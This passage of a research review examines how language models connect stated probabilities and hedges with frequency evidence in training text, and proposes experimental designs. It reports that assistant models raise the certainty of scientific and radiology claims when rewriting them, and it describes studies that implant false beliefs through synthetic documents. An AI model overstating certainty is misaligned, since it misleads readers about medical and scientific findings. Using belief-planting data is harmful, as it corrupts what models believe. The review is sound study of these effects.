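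The claim that larger models don't rely more on content rests on one 13-billion-parameter model, OLMo2-13B. Its preference data and reinforcement-learning problems also differed from those of OLMo2-7B, so size is only one possible reason for the gap between the two. Some later stages of post-training raised the ratio in OLMo-7B and a Llama model but not in the OLMo 2 models. OLMo2-13B had higher ratios on questions it answered correctly, but the smaller models did not.

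### Learning the words and choosing the number

Even a perfect version of the ratio wouldn't show how a model picks one number over another. A model could learn from confidence documents that a number belongs at this point and that 0.9 is more common than 0.37, while its information about the subject determines whether it writes 0.9 or 0.4. In that case, the number would still reflect the model's information about the subject, even if confidence documents had a large influence on it.

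Kumaran and colleagues found evidence for such a choice in Gemma 3 27B. They took the activations at the line break after an answer that the model had rated with low confidence and copied them to the same position after an answer it had rated highly. The second answer's rating fell, although the text of the question and answer was unchanged. Copying activations between two highly rated answers did not lower the rating. Changing the activations at the position that produces the answer's first word did not affect the rating. The model's confidence therefore depends on an assessment of the particular answer and is not just an imitation of confidence language in general.

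*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a weaker result for another OLMo model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. It scored the model's stated confidence on trivia questions with the Brier score, an average squared error where lower is better. The model scored 0.272, random numbers scored 0.275, and always writing 50% would have scored 0.25 or better. A probe on the model's activations scored 0.110, so the activations contained information about its chance of success that the stated number did not convey in a usable form. This fits Xia and colleagues' conclusion better than the Gemma result does, though the Brier score also penalises a model that ranks its answers sensibly but is too confident about all of them. The larger gpt-oss-20b scored 0.120 on the same questions, so not every model has this weakness.

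### Hedging as a habit of style

Words of doubt are easier than numbers to connect with training text, because their frequency differs visibly between kinds of writing. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) counted percentages and hedges in several collections of text for *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*. "100%" was especially common in newspapers, often in quotations from people expressing certainty, and "50%" was more common in books and Reddit comments than in scientific papers. The hedges and other certainty words most frequent in these collections also tended to be most frequent in the answers of six commercial models, with rank correlations of 0.33 to 0.53. The researchers don't know whether the models were trained on these collections, so the correlation may only show that models write roughly as people do.

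The same models hedged differently when the social setting changed. Ulmer and colleagues asked 250 trivia questions in several role-plays, such as an employee answering a boss. In a neutral setting, most models expressed confidence in words or numbers, or not at all. When playing a citizen addressing a monarch, they almost always expressed some uncertainty, often in both forms. The questions were identical, so the models' factual knowledge can't explain the difference.

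Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) also discuss court manners in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, a study of much smaller models. They trained a model with 318 million parameters on 1.56 billion tokens of Classical Chinese, with no later assistant training. They compared it with four sizes of the English model GPT-2 and three sizes of the Japanese model rinna, all trained only on next-token prediction. They asked each model familiar and unfamiliar questions, sampled at least 30 replies to each, and counted the replies that contained expressions such as "I don't know" or "perhaps".

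| Model | Training text | Hedging on familiar questions | Hedging on unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | histories, classics, scriptures, poetry | 8.3% | 3.5% |
| GPT-2 | web pages linked from Reddit | 2.7–5.7% | 3.7–4.7% |
| rinna | Japanese Wikipedia and web text | 0–0.7% | 0–0.7% |

The Chinese model hedged more on familiar topics than on unfamiliar ones. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a convention in its training text, where officials say "this foolish minister does not know" and then give a detailed answer. The model reproduces the phrase in the kind of dialogue where it usually occurs. Questions about the internet or Bitcoin don't fit that pattern, so the model makes up an answer without the modest phrasing.

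To test whether the models could tell fact from fiction, the researchers measured *perplexity*, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is higher when a text is less expected. The Chinese model's average perplexity was 31 for 92 openings about real historical events, 75 for 92 about invented events, and 133 for openings that put a real person into an invented episode. Real history was also more predictable for all four GPT-2 models and the largest rinna model. Chen and colleagues conclude that next-token training gives a model internal knowledge of what is true but never the ability to express doubt, which they argue requires an explicit training signal.

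The evidence for the first half of this conclusion is indirect. Perplexity here measures how surprising the researchers' sentence is to the model, not how unsure the model would be of its own answer. In English and Japanese, the questions in the hedging test also differed from the sentences in the perplexity test. No result shows, for any individual question, that a model was internally uncertain but didn't express that uncertainty.

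The hedging counts are also small. The GPT-2 models answered 10 familiar and 20 unfamiliar questions, and the rinna models answered 5 of each. The largest GPT-2 model hedged in 2.7% of familiar cases and 4.7% of unfamiliar ones. Even if every sampled reply counts as independent, the 95% interval for that increase runs from about −0.5 to 4.5 percentage points, so hedging could have more than doubled without the test detecting it. The researchers call the result for the Chinese model suggestive because it comes from seven checkpoints of a single training run. Counting keywords also can't distinguish a model's doubt from that of a character in a story.

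Chen and colleagues go further and claim that the conventions of the training text *entirely* determine how often a model hedges. But their models differ in language and size, and they used different questions and lists of hedges, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of style. They attribute the near-absence of hedging in Japanese to Wikipedia's encyclopedic tone, although the rinna models also learned from ordinary web pages. A stronger test would train one architecture on two versions of the same text, one with its hedges removed.

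The main idea is still plausible for larger models. Next-token training rewards a model for hedging where the writer hedged, and writers hedge out of their own ignorance or politeness. The loss has no term for what the model itself doesn't know. A large model might still learn to connect hedging with its own ignorance, since people are more often unsure about obscure subjects, which are also the ones the model has seen the least text about. The largest model in the study has 1.56 billion parameters and dates from 2019, so the study can't rule this out for current base models.

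Assistant training doesn't automatically supply the missing signal either. Ulmer and colleagues describe earlier work in which reward models, the networks that score responses during reinforcement learning, scored plain statements higher than hedged ones. Training on such scores can teach a model to state uncertain answers without hedging. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of tasks. They measured how consistently a model gave the same answer when it used a particular hedge. A model could use "perhaps" differently from people, as long as it used the word consistently.

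The models mostly failed this easier test. They used different hedges at similar levels of consistency, and the level for a given hedge changed from one set of tasks to another. For GPT-5, a hedge's level on one part of a set predicted its level on the rest of that set with an average error of 0.11, but the average error on other sets was 0.26. The order of most models' hedges looked stable largely because the rankings included sentences with no hedge. Without those sentences, the correlation between rankings for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27.

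### Building hedges from a model's own answers

If ordinary text doesn't connect a model's hedges with its own uncertainty, developers can create training text that does. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) do this in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, with a method they call Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. For each of 5,654 trivia questions, they sampled ten answers from the model. They measured the confidence of each answer as the share of the other nine that did not contradict it, and converted that share into a hedge using studies of how people interpret such words. A share between 0.55 and 0.70, for example, became "likely". They then added the hedges to the answers and fine-tuned the model on them, without needing to know which answers were correct.

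Suppose the model names Woody Allen as a film's director in seven of ten samples and a different person in each of the other three. Each Woody Allen answer agrees with six of the other nine, or 67%, so the training set gains seven sentences of the form "It is likely that Woody Allen directed the film". Each of the other three answers agrees with none, which is "impossible" on the scale, so it becomes "It is impossible that [name] directed the film".

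The loss formula implies that a model that fits these ten sentences perfectly begins with "It is likely" with probability 0.7, and then gives Woody Allen a probability near 1. The overall probability of naming Woody Allen is still 0.7, but measuring it only after the word "likely" would give a much higher figure. As with "probably" in the bridge sentences, the continuation probability has to include all the hedged versions of the same claim.

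Eikema and colleagues measured faithfulness by comparing how decisive an answer sounds with how consistently the model gives it. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0.5 means the two are unrelated. The table shows the results for the assistant version of OLMo2-13B on three sets of trivia questions: PopQA, Natural Questions (NQ) and TriviaQA. Only PopQA supplied training questions.

| Version | Faithfulness: PopQA | NQ | TriviaQA | Accuracy: PopQA | NQ | TriviaQA |
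|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 23.6% | 44.7% | 66.1% |
| Original, with a request to express uncertainty | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 24.9% | 48.0% | 69.2% |
| Tuned, hedge within the sentence | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 21.9% | 41.4% | 65.7% |
| Tuned, hedge after the answer | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 23.1% | 41.1% | 64.9% |

The gain carried over to the two sets left out of training, so the model had learned more than which hedge goes with which question. Its hedges also depended on the answer, not just on how hard the question was. When the researchers sampled several answers to the same question, the model called its usual answer "very likely" and a rare one "almost impossible". Replacing the hedges with a different set of words worked equally well.

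On PopQA, the model with hedges inside its sentences often used the bottom of the scale, calling its own answer "impossible" 34% of the time and "almost impossible" another 20%. When ten samples name ten different directors, the model doesn't know who made the film, but that doesn't justify calling each name impossible. The accuracy figures also count an answer as correct whenever the right name appears, even in a sentence that denies it, so a reader who took such a sentence literally would be misled.

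### Using correct answers to adjust the confidence

A model can also give the same false answer in all ten samples, in which case Faithful Uncertainty Tuning trains it to call that answer certain, as Eikema and colleagues acknowledge. The risk is greater in assistant models, whose answers Nakkiran and colleagues found less well calibrated than those of base models.

Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Distillation*, correct a model's answer frequencies before training it to state them as confidence. They sample 100 answers to each of 20,000 questions, group those with the same meaning and calculate how often each meaning occurs. They then use the known correct answers to fit a curve that converts these frequencies to the share of answers that are right. If answers that a model gives 95% of the time are right only 60% of the time, the curve converts 0.95 to 0.60. They divide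 the corrected values into five levels, from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence", append the level to each answer and fine-tune the model on the result.

They measured how often a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. They compared this score with the same models' score when a prompt simply asked for their confidence.

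| Model and questions | Separation, prompted | Separation, tuned | Accuracy, prompted | Accuracy, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B, academic subjects | 0.587 | 0.693 | 63.7% | 60.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, academic subjects | 0.548 | 0.743 | 61.3% | 53.2% |
| Ministral 8B, social situations | 0.539 | 0.632 | 72.1% | 71.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, social situations | 0.545 | 0.784 | 68.5% | 65.3% |

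Hager and colleagues say that overall accuracy didn't fall notably, but Llama lost 8 points on the academic questions. Part of the loss may come from the wrong answers in the training set, which are needed as examples of low confidence. In an experiment with a smaller model, including three wrong answers per question instead of none raised the separation from 0.723 to 0.757 but lowered accuracy from 52.9% to 44.7%.

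The correction works best with questions the model hasn't trained on, because memorised answers make its frequencies look more reliable than they are on new questions. For a model that had not seen the calibration questions, the tuned confidence scored 0.751 and a measure built from token probabilities scored 0.667. The scores were 0.873 and 0.892 for a model that had already trained on them.

*Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty* (Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur, 2024) describes an earlier method, in which the model judges whether its own answer is true or false. The probability it gives to "true" determines the hedge, after a similar correction. Chaudhry and colleagues got the best calibration by placing the hedge after the answer, whereas Eikema and colleagues did better with the hedge inside the sentence. The two results don't directly conflict, because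 the first study measured agreement with the facts and the second measured agreement with the model's own answers.

The two sampling methods work because they base each hedge in the training set on how often the model itself gives that answer. Ordinary text lacks this link, since a newspaper's "probably" expresses the reporter's uncertainty. The stated probabilities match the model's answer frequencies by design, exactly in one method and after a correction in the other, so the loss on the hedge is lowest when the model's words follow its own distribution of answers.

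That design also limits what we can learn from a tuned model about the two kinds of evidence. If its stated confidence matches its answer frequencies, the match may come entirely from the fine-tuning. Neither study reports what happens when later training changes those frequencies, for example by adding 70 documents that predict the bridge's closure and 30 that deny it. If the stated confidence changed along with the answers, the model would be using its current distribution. If not, the model would have learned during fine-tuning which confidence to state for each kind of answer.

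## Why natural text rarely separates the two sources

In a fine-tuning experiment, the researcher decides how many documents make a claim and what probability they state. In ordinary text, nobody controls either, and the share of writers who assert a claim tends to rise and fall with the probability they attach to it. A sentence that states a probability also adds to the mentions of the claim. Researchers face both problems when they work backwards from a trained model to its training documents, as Xia and colleagues did for verbal confidence.

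### Doubt and disagreement go together

Writers hedge more where people disagree, and the best evidence for this comes from science. In *Investigating Disagreement in the Scientific Literature*, Lamers, Boyack and colleagues (2021) searched 118 million sentences that cite other work for phrases such as "no consensus" and "controversy". They kept only the searches for which two readers each judged at least 80% of a sample to be real disagreement. Those searches matched 0.61% of the sentences in the social sciences and humanities, 0.41% in biomedicine, 0.29% in the life and earth sciences, 0.15% in physics and engineering, and 0.06% in mathematics and computer science. They report that an earlier study of uncertain wording, by Chen, Song and Heo (2018), found much the same order, with the social sciences first, followed by medicine, environmental science and engineering.

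The two measures overlap a little because the later study took some of its starting phrases from the earlier one. Lamers and colleagues warn that a writer who hedges a cited result with "may" isn't disagreeing with it. The word is also more common in sentences that cite papers about methods. Comparing whole fields can't show that the particular claims people dispute are the ones they hedge.

Similarly, a single claim probably loses its hedges over time as more documents agree with it. *Hedge detection as a lens on framing in the GMO debates* (2012) quotes the linguist Ken Hyland, who held that an unhedged claim in a research article is probably not new knowledge. If Hyland is right, writers hedge a claim while it is new and has few supporters, then drop the hedges once it is accepted and many articles repeat it.

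Some hedging has nothing to do with how much researchers agree. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reviews studies that found more hedging in German than in Chinese articles on applied linguistics, and more by native English speakers than by native Vietnamese speakers in another field. Pei and Jurgens (2021), in *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, trained a model to rate how certain a sentence sounds and ran it on 55,000 abstracts. Findings sounded more certain in lower-impact journals and in papers with more authors. Even when the amount of agreement stays the same, such differences don't isolate the effect of hedging, because the language, journal or team also changes and a model can learn to weigh sources differently.

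### Probabilities that people work out from frequencies

People often arrive at a probability by counting. A doctor who says that a drug helps 70% of patients is usually repeating the result of a trial. *Centralized "big science" communities more likely generate non-replicable results* (2018) uses the number of published findings for and against each claim about a drug's effect on a gene to estimate the claim's probability of support. Claims with more support were more likely to replicate, with the estimated chance rising from about 0.5 for the least supported to 0.705 for the most supported. An author who quotes such an estimate adds a stated probability to the same literature that the frequency came from.

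The stated figure doesn't have to equal the proportion. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, point out that if independent judges are each right more often than not, a large majority of them is almost certainly right. Suppose ten columnists independently predict whether a bridge will close, each is right 70% of the time, and closure had a 50% chance beforehand. If seven predict closure and three don't, the odds of closure are (0.7/0.3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, a probability of 97%. With a split of six to four, the probability is 84%, and with eight to two it is 99%. A careful forecaster would therefore state a much higher figure than the proportion, but the two would still rise together. If the columnists had all copied one source, their agreement would be much weaker evidence.

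Writers also describe the split in opinion itself. For the flat-Earth question, Wagner and Abend give the example of an answer that most people think the Earth is round and a minority disagrees. This answer puts a frequency into words, but the frequency is how many people hold a belief, not how likely the belief is to be true. A program that collected stated percentages could easily confuse the two.

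Many claims appear too rarely to give a useful frequency. Of the drug and gene claims, 89% had support in only one article and another 8% in two. A claim that appears once, with no denial, has a frequency of 1 whether or not it is true, so only its wording can express doubt.

Some training sets deliberately make the link between frequencies and stated probabilities exact, as Eikema and colleagues did with their hedges. They sampled the model's answers without any decoding method that favours common ones, so that the proportions in the training set would match the model's own.

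### A forecast also mentions the claim

If 100 documents contain the sentence "There is a 70% chance that the bridge will close," the words "the bridge will close" occur 100 times and "the bridge will not close" never occurs. The same is true if the stated chance is 20%. For a model that learned the claim without its stated probability, all 100 documents would count as support in both cases.

Slocum and colleagues tested a much stronger qualification than a hedge. They began every synthetic document with a warning that someone had inserted the text into training data to make models believe something false. In another version, the warning also identified the false parts. Both versions weakened the models' belief in the egregious claims but had little effect on belief in the more plausible ones. Yet the models easily spotted the warning when asked whether the documents were trustworthy, so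 the ability to understand a disclaimer evidently doesn't ensure that the disclaimer affects what a model learns in training.

One instruction that did work was an order to pretend the false facts were true. The researchers trained a model on conversations that opened with the facts and this order. Without that opening, the model no longer treated the facts as true. The researchers suspect that the training changed how the model role-plays but not how it answers otherwise.

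A model might therefore learn almost the same thing from a hedged sentence as from a plain assertion. The experiment gives reason to suspect this but doesn't confirm it, because none of the warnings included a probability. A warning at the top of a page is also easier to separate from the claim than "a 70% chance that", which is part of the sentence and changes its meaning.

### Hedges and percentages have frequencies of their own

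As with confidence expressed in words, a model may write "70%" just because people write it often. Ulmer and colleagues cite one study that found some numbers far more common than others in the Pile, a large collection of training text, and another that found small and round numbers over-represented in British English. They also examined four assistant-training datasets. In three of them, phrases that strengthen a claim outnumbered phrases that weaken it, though many phrases fit neither group.

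The meaning of a verbal hedge also depends on how common the event is. Ulmer and colleagues describe experiments in which people read the same expression as a higher probability when it referred to a frequent event than to a rare one. The word "likely" therefore carries some information about frequency, so even with a perfect list of the hedges in a text, we could not measure asserted probability independently of frequency.

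No list of words picks out only expressions of likelihood, because the same word can have other meanings. According to *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models*, "may" expresses likelihood in 83% of its uses in mostly written American English, but "must" does so in only 16%, and usually expresses something else, such as obligation. A program that counted every "must" in such text as a sign of certainty would therefore be wrong most of the time. The proportions also vary between kinds of text. In one collection of speech to young children, "may" expressed likelihood in 44% of its uses and "must" in 65%.

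Pei and Jurgens compared the number of hedges in scientific findings with readers' ratings of how certain the findings sounded, and found a correlation of only 0.55. They had chosen many of the sentences to include plenty of hedges. In a random sample, where hedges were scarce, a formula based on hedge words predicted the ratings no better than chance. A writer who says that only further research can establish whether a link is causal expresses a great deal of doubt without using any word from the usual lists of hedges.

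Stated probabilities also seem to vary little. *RIGOURATE* (2026) finds that scientific claims are mostly worded confidently, and Pei and Jurgens mention an earlier dataset in which 87% of the material was very certain. These findings are hard to reconcile with Hyland's remark about new knowledge, unless most sentences in an article repeat what its readers already accept.

### What nobody bothers to write

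*Reporting bias* is the tendency of writers to leave out the obvious and dwell on the unusual. The term comes from Gordon and Van Durme (2013), and *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) repeats two of their examples. Few people mention that grass is green, and plane crashes appear in the news far more than motorcycle crashes, although motorcycle crashes may well be more common.

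Measuring the bias requires a record of the truth other than text. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) criticises an earlier study of colours for taking its correct answers from word pairs in Wikipedia, which have the same bias. It instead uses people's direct answers about what colour things are.

The bias affects some judgements more than others. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) argues that the bias makes likely and unlikely events hard to tell apart, because people write about unlikely events at length. Impossible events are nearly absent from text, so models correctly give them low probabilities. *ALL Dolphins Are Intelligent and SOME Are Friendly* (2021) summarises a related finding by Shwartz and Choi that language models judged common but unspoken events better than older methods but overestimated very rare ones.

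Large models do not always copy the bias. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked models for the typical colours of objects in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* Earlier studies had found that smaller models such as GPT-2 exaggerated the bias, but the much larger PaLM and GPT-3 overcame some of it, at least where it came from words that often occur side by side. Phrase counts are therefore a poor guide to what such models have learned.

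Reporting bias probably also limits when people state probabilities. Hardly anyone writes that there is a 99.9% chance that grass is green. People state probabilities about open questions, and documents disagree on those same questions, so text has few cases in which writers all agree and also give a number.

Frequent news reports of plane crashes are compatible with safety articles that state a tiny risk, so plane crashes don't separate the two kinds of evidence. Each report is about a flight that crashed, while the stated risk applies to all flights, most of which never appear in the news. A model can fit both by giving a low probability to a crash on tomorrow's flight and a high probability to the word "crashed" in a headline about a plane.

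### How retelling changes the probability

People often don't preserve a hedge when they repeat someone else's claim. *A Scalable and Adaptive Method for Finding Semantically Equivalent Cue Words* (2017) cites a 2001 article in which Horn reported that scientists often change the hedges when they paraphrase earlier conclusions.

The evidence is mixed on whether journalists remove doubt from scientific findings, as they are often accused of doing. Pei and Jurgens matched 6,586 findings in abstracts with the same findings in the news, and the news versions sounded less certain on average. Journalists replaced exact figures with words like "roughly", although they also tended to drop the scientists' own expressions of doubt. *Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases* (2022) used 1.1 million pairs from all parts of papers. It found the same softening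 for abstracts, but journalists stated findings from the limitations sections more strongly than the scientists had.

Language models now do much of this rewriting. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave five models 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports to paraphrase or to rewrite for a newspaper or a patient. For each original and its new version, another model judged which sounded more certain, without being told which was the original. The table shows how often certainty rose or fell.

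| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, as news | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

The same judge found a change in 23.9% of human-written news sentences about the same findings. The comparison is rough because the journalists had other aims and more context. The percentages are also rough because people agreed poorly on which of two sentences sounded more certain, though the judge matched their average judgment better than a typical person did.

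When rewriting, most of the models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. On the scientific sentences, the ratio of raising to lowering was 1.5 to 2 for three of the five models and about 1 for GPT-5.4 nano and Llama. All except GPT-5.4 nano strengthened 50–75% of the least certain sentences and weakened 20–50% of the most certain. Rewriting therefore narrows the range of asserted probabilities from both ends, but more from the bottom. Repeated rewriting can increase the effect. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. For the scientific sentences, most of the change came in the first round.

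Larger versions didn't reliably do better. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the level of certainty in 55.7% of its news rewrites, less often than Haiku, but GPT-5.4 did so in 46.1%, slightly more often than its nano version. Instructions to preserve the meaning, avoid unsupported content and keep the certainty the same lowered the average for paraphrases from 50.6% to 40.1%. They removed most of the overall shift towards greater certainty, but many individual changes remained.

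Belem and colleagues tested whether models are more likely to strengthen claims they already treat as true, and found no meaningful correlation. They suggest that the models may have learned the conventions of each genre, or that assistant training rewards a decisive tone.

Retelling can turn a stated probability into evidence from frequency. Suppose one forecaster gives a bridge a 70% chance of closing, and 100 websites rewrite the forecast. If 20 of them drop the number and say the bridge will close, the training data gains 20 unqualified claims and no denials, all based on the opinion of one forecaster who was unsure.

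### Why regression can't split the effect

An analyst might still hope to recover the two effects statistically. Let f be the share of documents on a topic that affirm a claim, and p the average probability that documents state for it. With one observation per topic, a simple model of a readout is

readout = a + b·f + c·p + error

Here b is the effect of frequency evidence and c the effect of asserted probability. If r is the correlation between f and p across n topics, s² the variance of f and σ² the variance of the error, then the variance of the estimate of b is

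Var(b) = σ² / [n · s² · (1 − r²)]

The variance of the estimate of c has the same form, with the variance of p in place of s². The correlation between f and p multiplies both variances by 1/(1 − r²). At r = 0.95 this factor is about 10.3, so the standard errors are about 3.2 times as large. Estimating b from 300 topics is then only about as precise as estimating it from 29 topics where f and p are uncorrelated. Openly uncertain sentences are also scarce, which reduces the spread of p and makes c even harder to estimate. Halving the standard deviation of p quadruples the variance of the estimate of c.

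The errors in b and c tend to cancel, so their sum is well determined. If f and p have the same spread, the variance of b + c is about a tenth of the variance of either one. An analyst could learn that the readout rises by 8 points when f and p both rise by 10, and still not know whether frequency accounts for all of that rise, half of it or none.

Suppose the frequency f and the stated probability p can each be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, and that they match for 95% of topics while the other 5% are spread evenly over all nine combinations. The correlation between f and p is then exactly 0.95. Out of 300 topics, only about 10 have an f that differs from p, and how credit is divided between f and p depends entirely on those 10. These topics are also likely to be unusual in other ways. For example, experts and the public may disagree about them, so the type of source differs as well.

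More data would eventually reduce the random error, but not the bias from measuring p badly. Suppose that only asserted probability has an effect, with b = 0 and c = 1, and that the analyst measures f perfectly. For p, the analyst uses a count of hedges that has a correlation of 0.55 with the true value, the figure Pei and Jurgens found for judged certainty. If the errors in that count are unrelated to f, then with unlimited data and r = 0.95 the regression gives c = 0.04 and b = 0.91. Nearly all of the effect is wrongly assigned to frequency because f is more closely correlated with the true p than the hedge count is.

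The answer also depends on what f counts. For example, a topic might have 50 documents that say the bridge will close, 50 that say it won't, and 300 forecasts that all state the same probability.

| How f treats a forecast | f with 300 forecasts of 80% | f with 300 forecasts of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves it out | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Counts it as an affirmation | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Divides it in proportion to the stated chance | 0.725 | 0.275 |

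If f covers bare claims only, any change the forecasts cause has to show up in c or in the error. If f counts every mention, a model that ignores the percentages will appear to follow frequency closely. Under the third rule, f already contains p, so the regression can't treat them as separate causes. The right-hand column suggests a test. The model is counting mentions if 300 forecasts of a 20% chance *raise* the continuation probability of closure above 0.5, and it is using the stated percentages if they lower it.

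### A crossed design

Researchers can instead write the training text themselves. In a crossed design, they set the frequency f and the stated probability p separately, each at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and train on all nine combinations. If each combination has the same number of topics, f and p are uncorrelated. Including 0.5 shows whether the effect is nonlinear, as it would be if a model pushed every majority towards certainty. Testing only 0.5 would not be enough, because a model that had learned nothing might also answer 0.5.

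Each topic could be an invented event with 100 predictions without probabilities, of which 20, 50 or 80 say it will happen, and 100 forecasts that state a probability. Half of the forecasts would give the chance that the event happens and half the chance that it doesn't, so that the forecasts mention both outcomes equally often whatever the probability. All the documents would be the same length and come from the same invented newspapers, each of which would print both kinds. The researcher would randomly assign each topic a combination of affirming predictions and stated probability, then measure the model's continuation probability and its stated estimate before and after training.

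A language model would probably write the documents, and the results on rewriting suggest that it would alter some of the probabilities. A researcher could prevent this by using a fixed template for the sentence with the number and checking the surrounding text for stray claims.

Training could spoil the experiment because the loss already determines how the model continues any opening that the bare predictions share. Meinke and Evans left some countries out of their profiles for this reason. The forecasts' influence can only appear after wording that neither set of documents used, so the test needs new openings as well as the familiar one.

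The other danger is that a model trained on dozens of topics in which forecasts and predictions are unrelated could learn that forecasts are no guide to anything else. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' models similarly learned to discount definitions with an unreliable tag. Training a separate copy of the model on each topic avoids this but takes much more compute.

Existing experiments cover parts of the grid.

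| Experiment | Evidence in | Frequency evidence | Stated likelihood | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treutlein and colleagues, coins | training | heads from 0.2 to 0.8 | none | both |
| Krestnikov, mathematics | training | correct solutions from 0.2 to 0.5 | none | continuation |
| Meinke and Evans, teachers | training | 0.2 or 0.8, in other countries | "almost all" or "almost none" | continuation |
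| Slocum and colleagues, false facts | training | documents all agree | not varied | mainly answers to questions |
| Li and colleagues, coins | prompt | flips, various proportions | numbers, usually 0.25 to 0.75 | both |

The coin and mathematics experiments vary f but have no p, so they fall outside the grid. The teacher task comes closest to the corners, including the two where the evidence conflicts, but its statements give rates in words, not numbers, and its examples concern neighbouring countries. Li and colleagues set numerical probabilities against outcomes, but only in prompts. None of these studies fills the six conflicting cells with numerical probabilities in training data, although others may have.

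### Do invented topics behave like familiar ones?

An advantage of invented topics is that the researcher knows every document about them. One objection is that a model may treat an unknown bridge in an unknown town differently from a subject it has read about many times. Pham and colleagues found that real and invented conflicts look different inside a network, which supports this objection.

In the disclaimer experiment, Slocum and colleagues found that warnings weakened belief only in egregious facts, so their effect depended on what the model already believed. Invented events are mostly plausible, and nothing in earlier training contradicts them. If hedges behave like those warnings, p would have little effect in an experiment on invented events, and that result would not carry over to claims the model already doubts. The amount of text also matters, because implanting a false fact usually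 took thousands of documents, and 200 per topic might not change a familiar belief.

Familiar topics have the opposite weakness. Their frequencies also reflect older training text, which contains the hedges, retellings and omissions that the design is supposed to exclude.

A model also has prior expectations about invented topics. Its training data covers other bridges and roughly how often they close, and people, at least, read "likely" as a higher number when an event is common. One way to address this objection is to add prior plausibility as a third factor. The researcher could choose invented events that the untrained model rates as improbable, even and probable, cross these levels with f and p, and add a few familiar claims for comparison. If the effects of f and p stay about the same at all three levels, the objection is much weaker. If the effect of p grows as the claim becomes less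 plausible, as the disclaimer results suggest it might, a single figure for how much stated probabilities affect a model would be misleading. The researcher would then have to report the size of the effect together with the starting probability at which it was measured.
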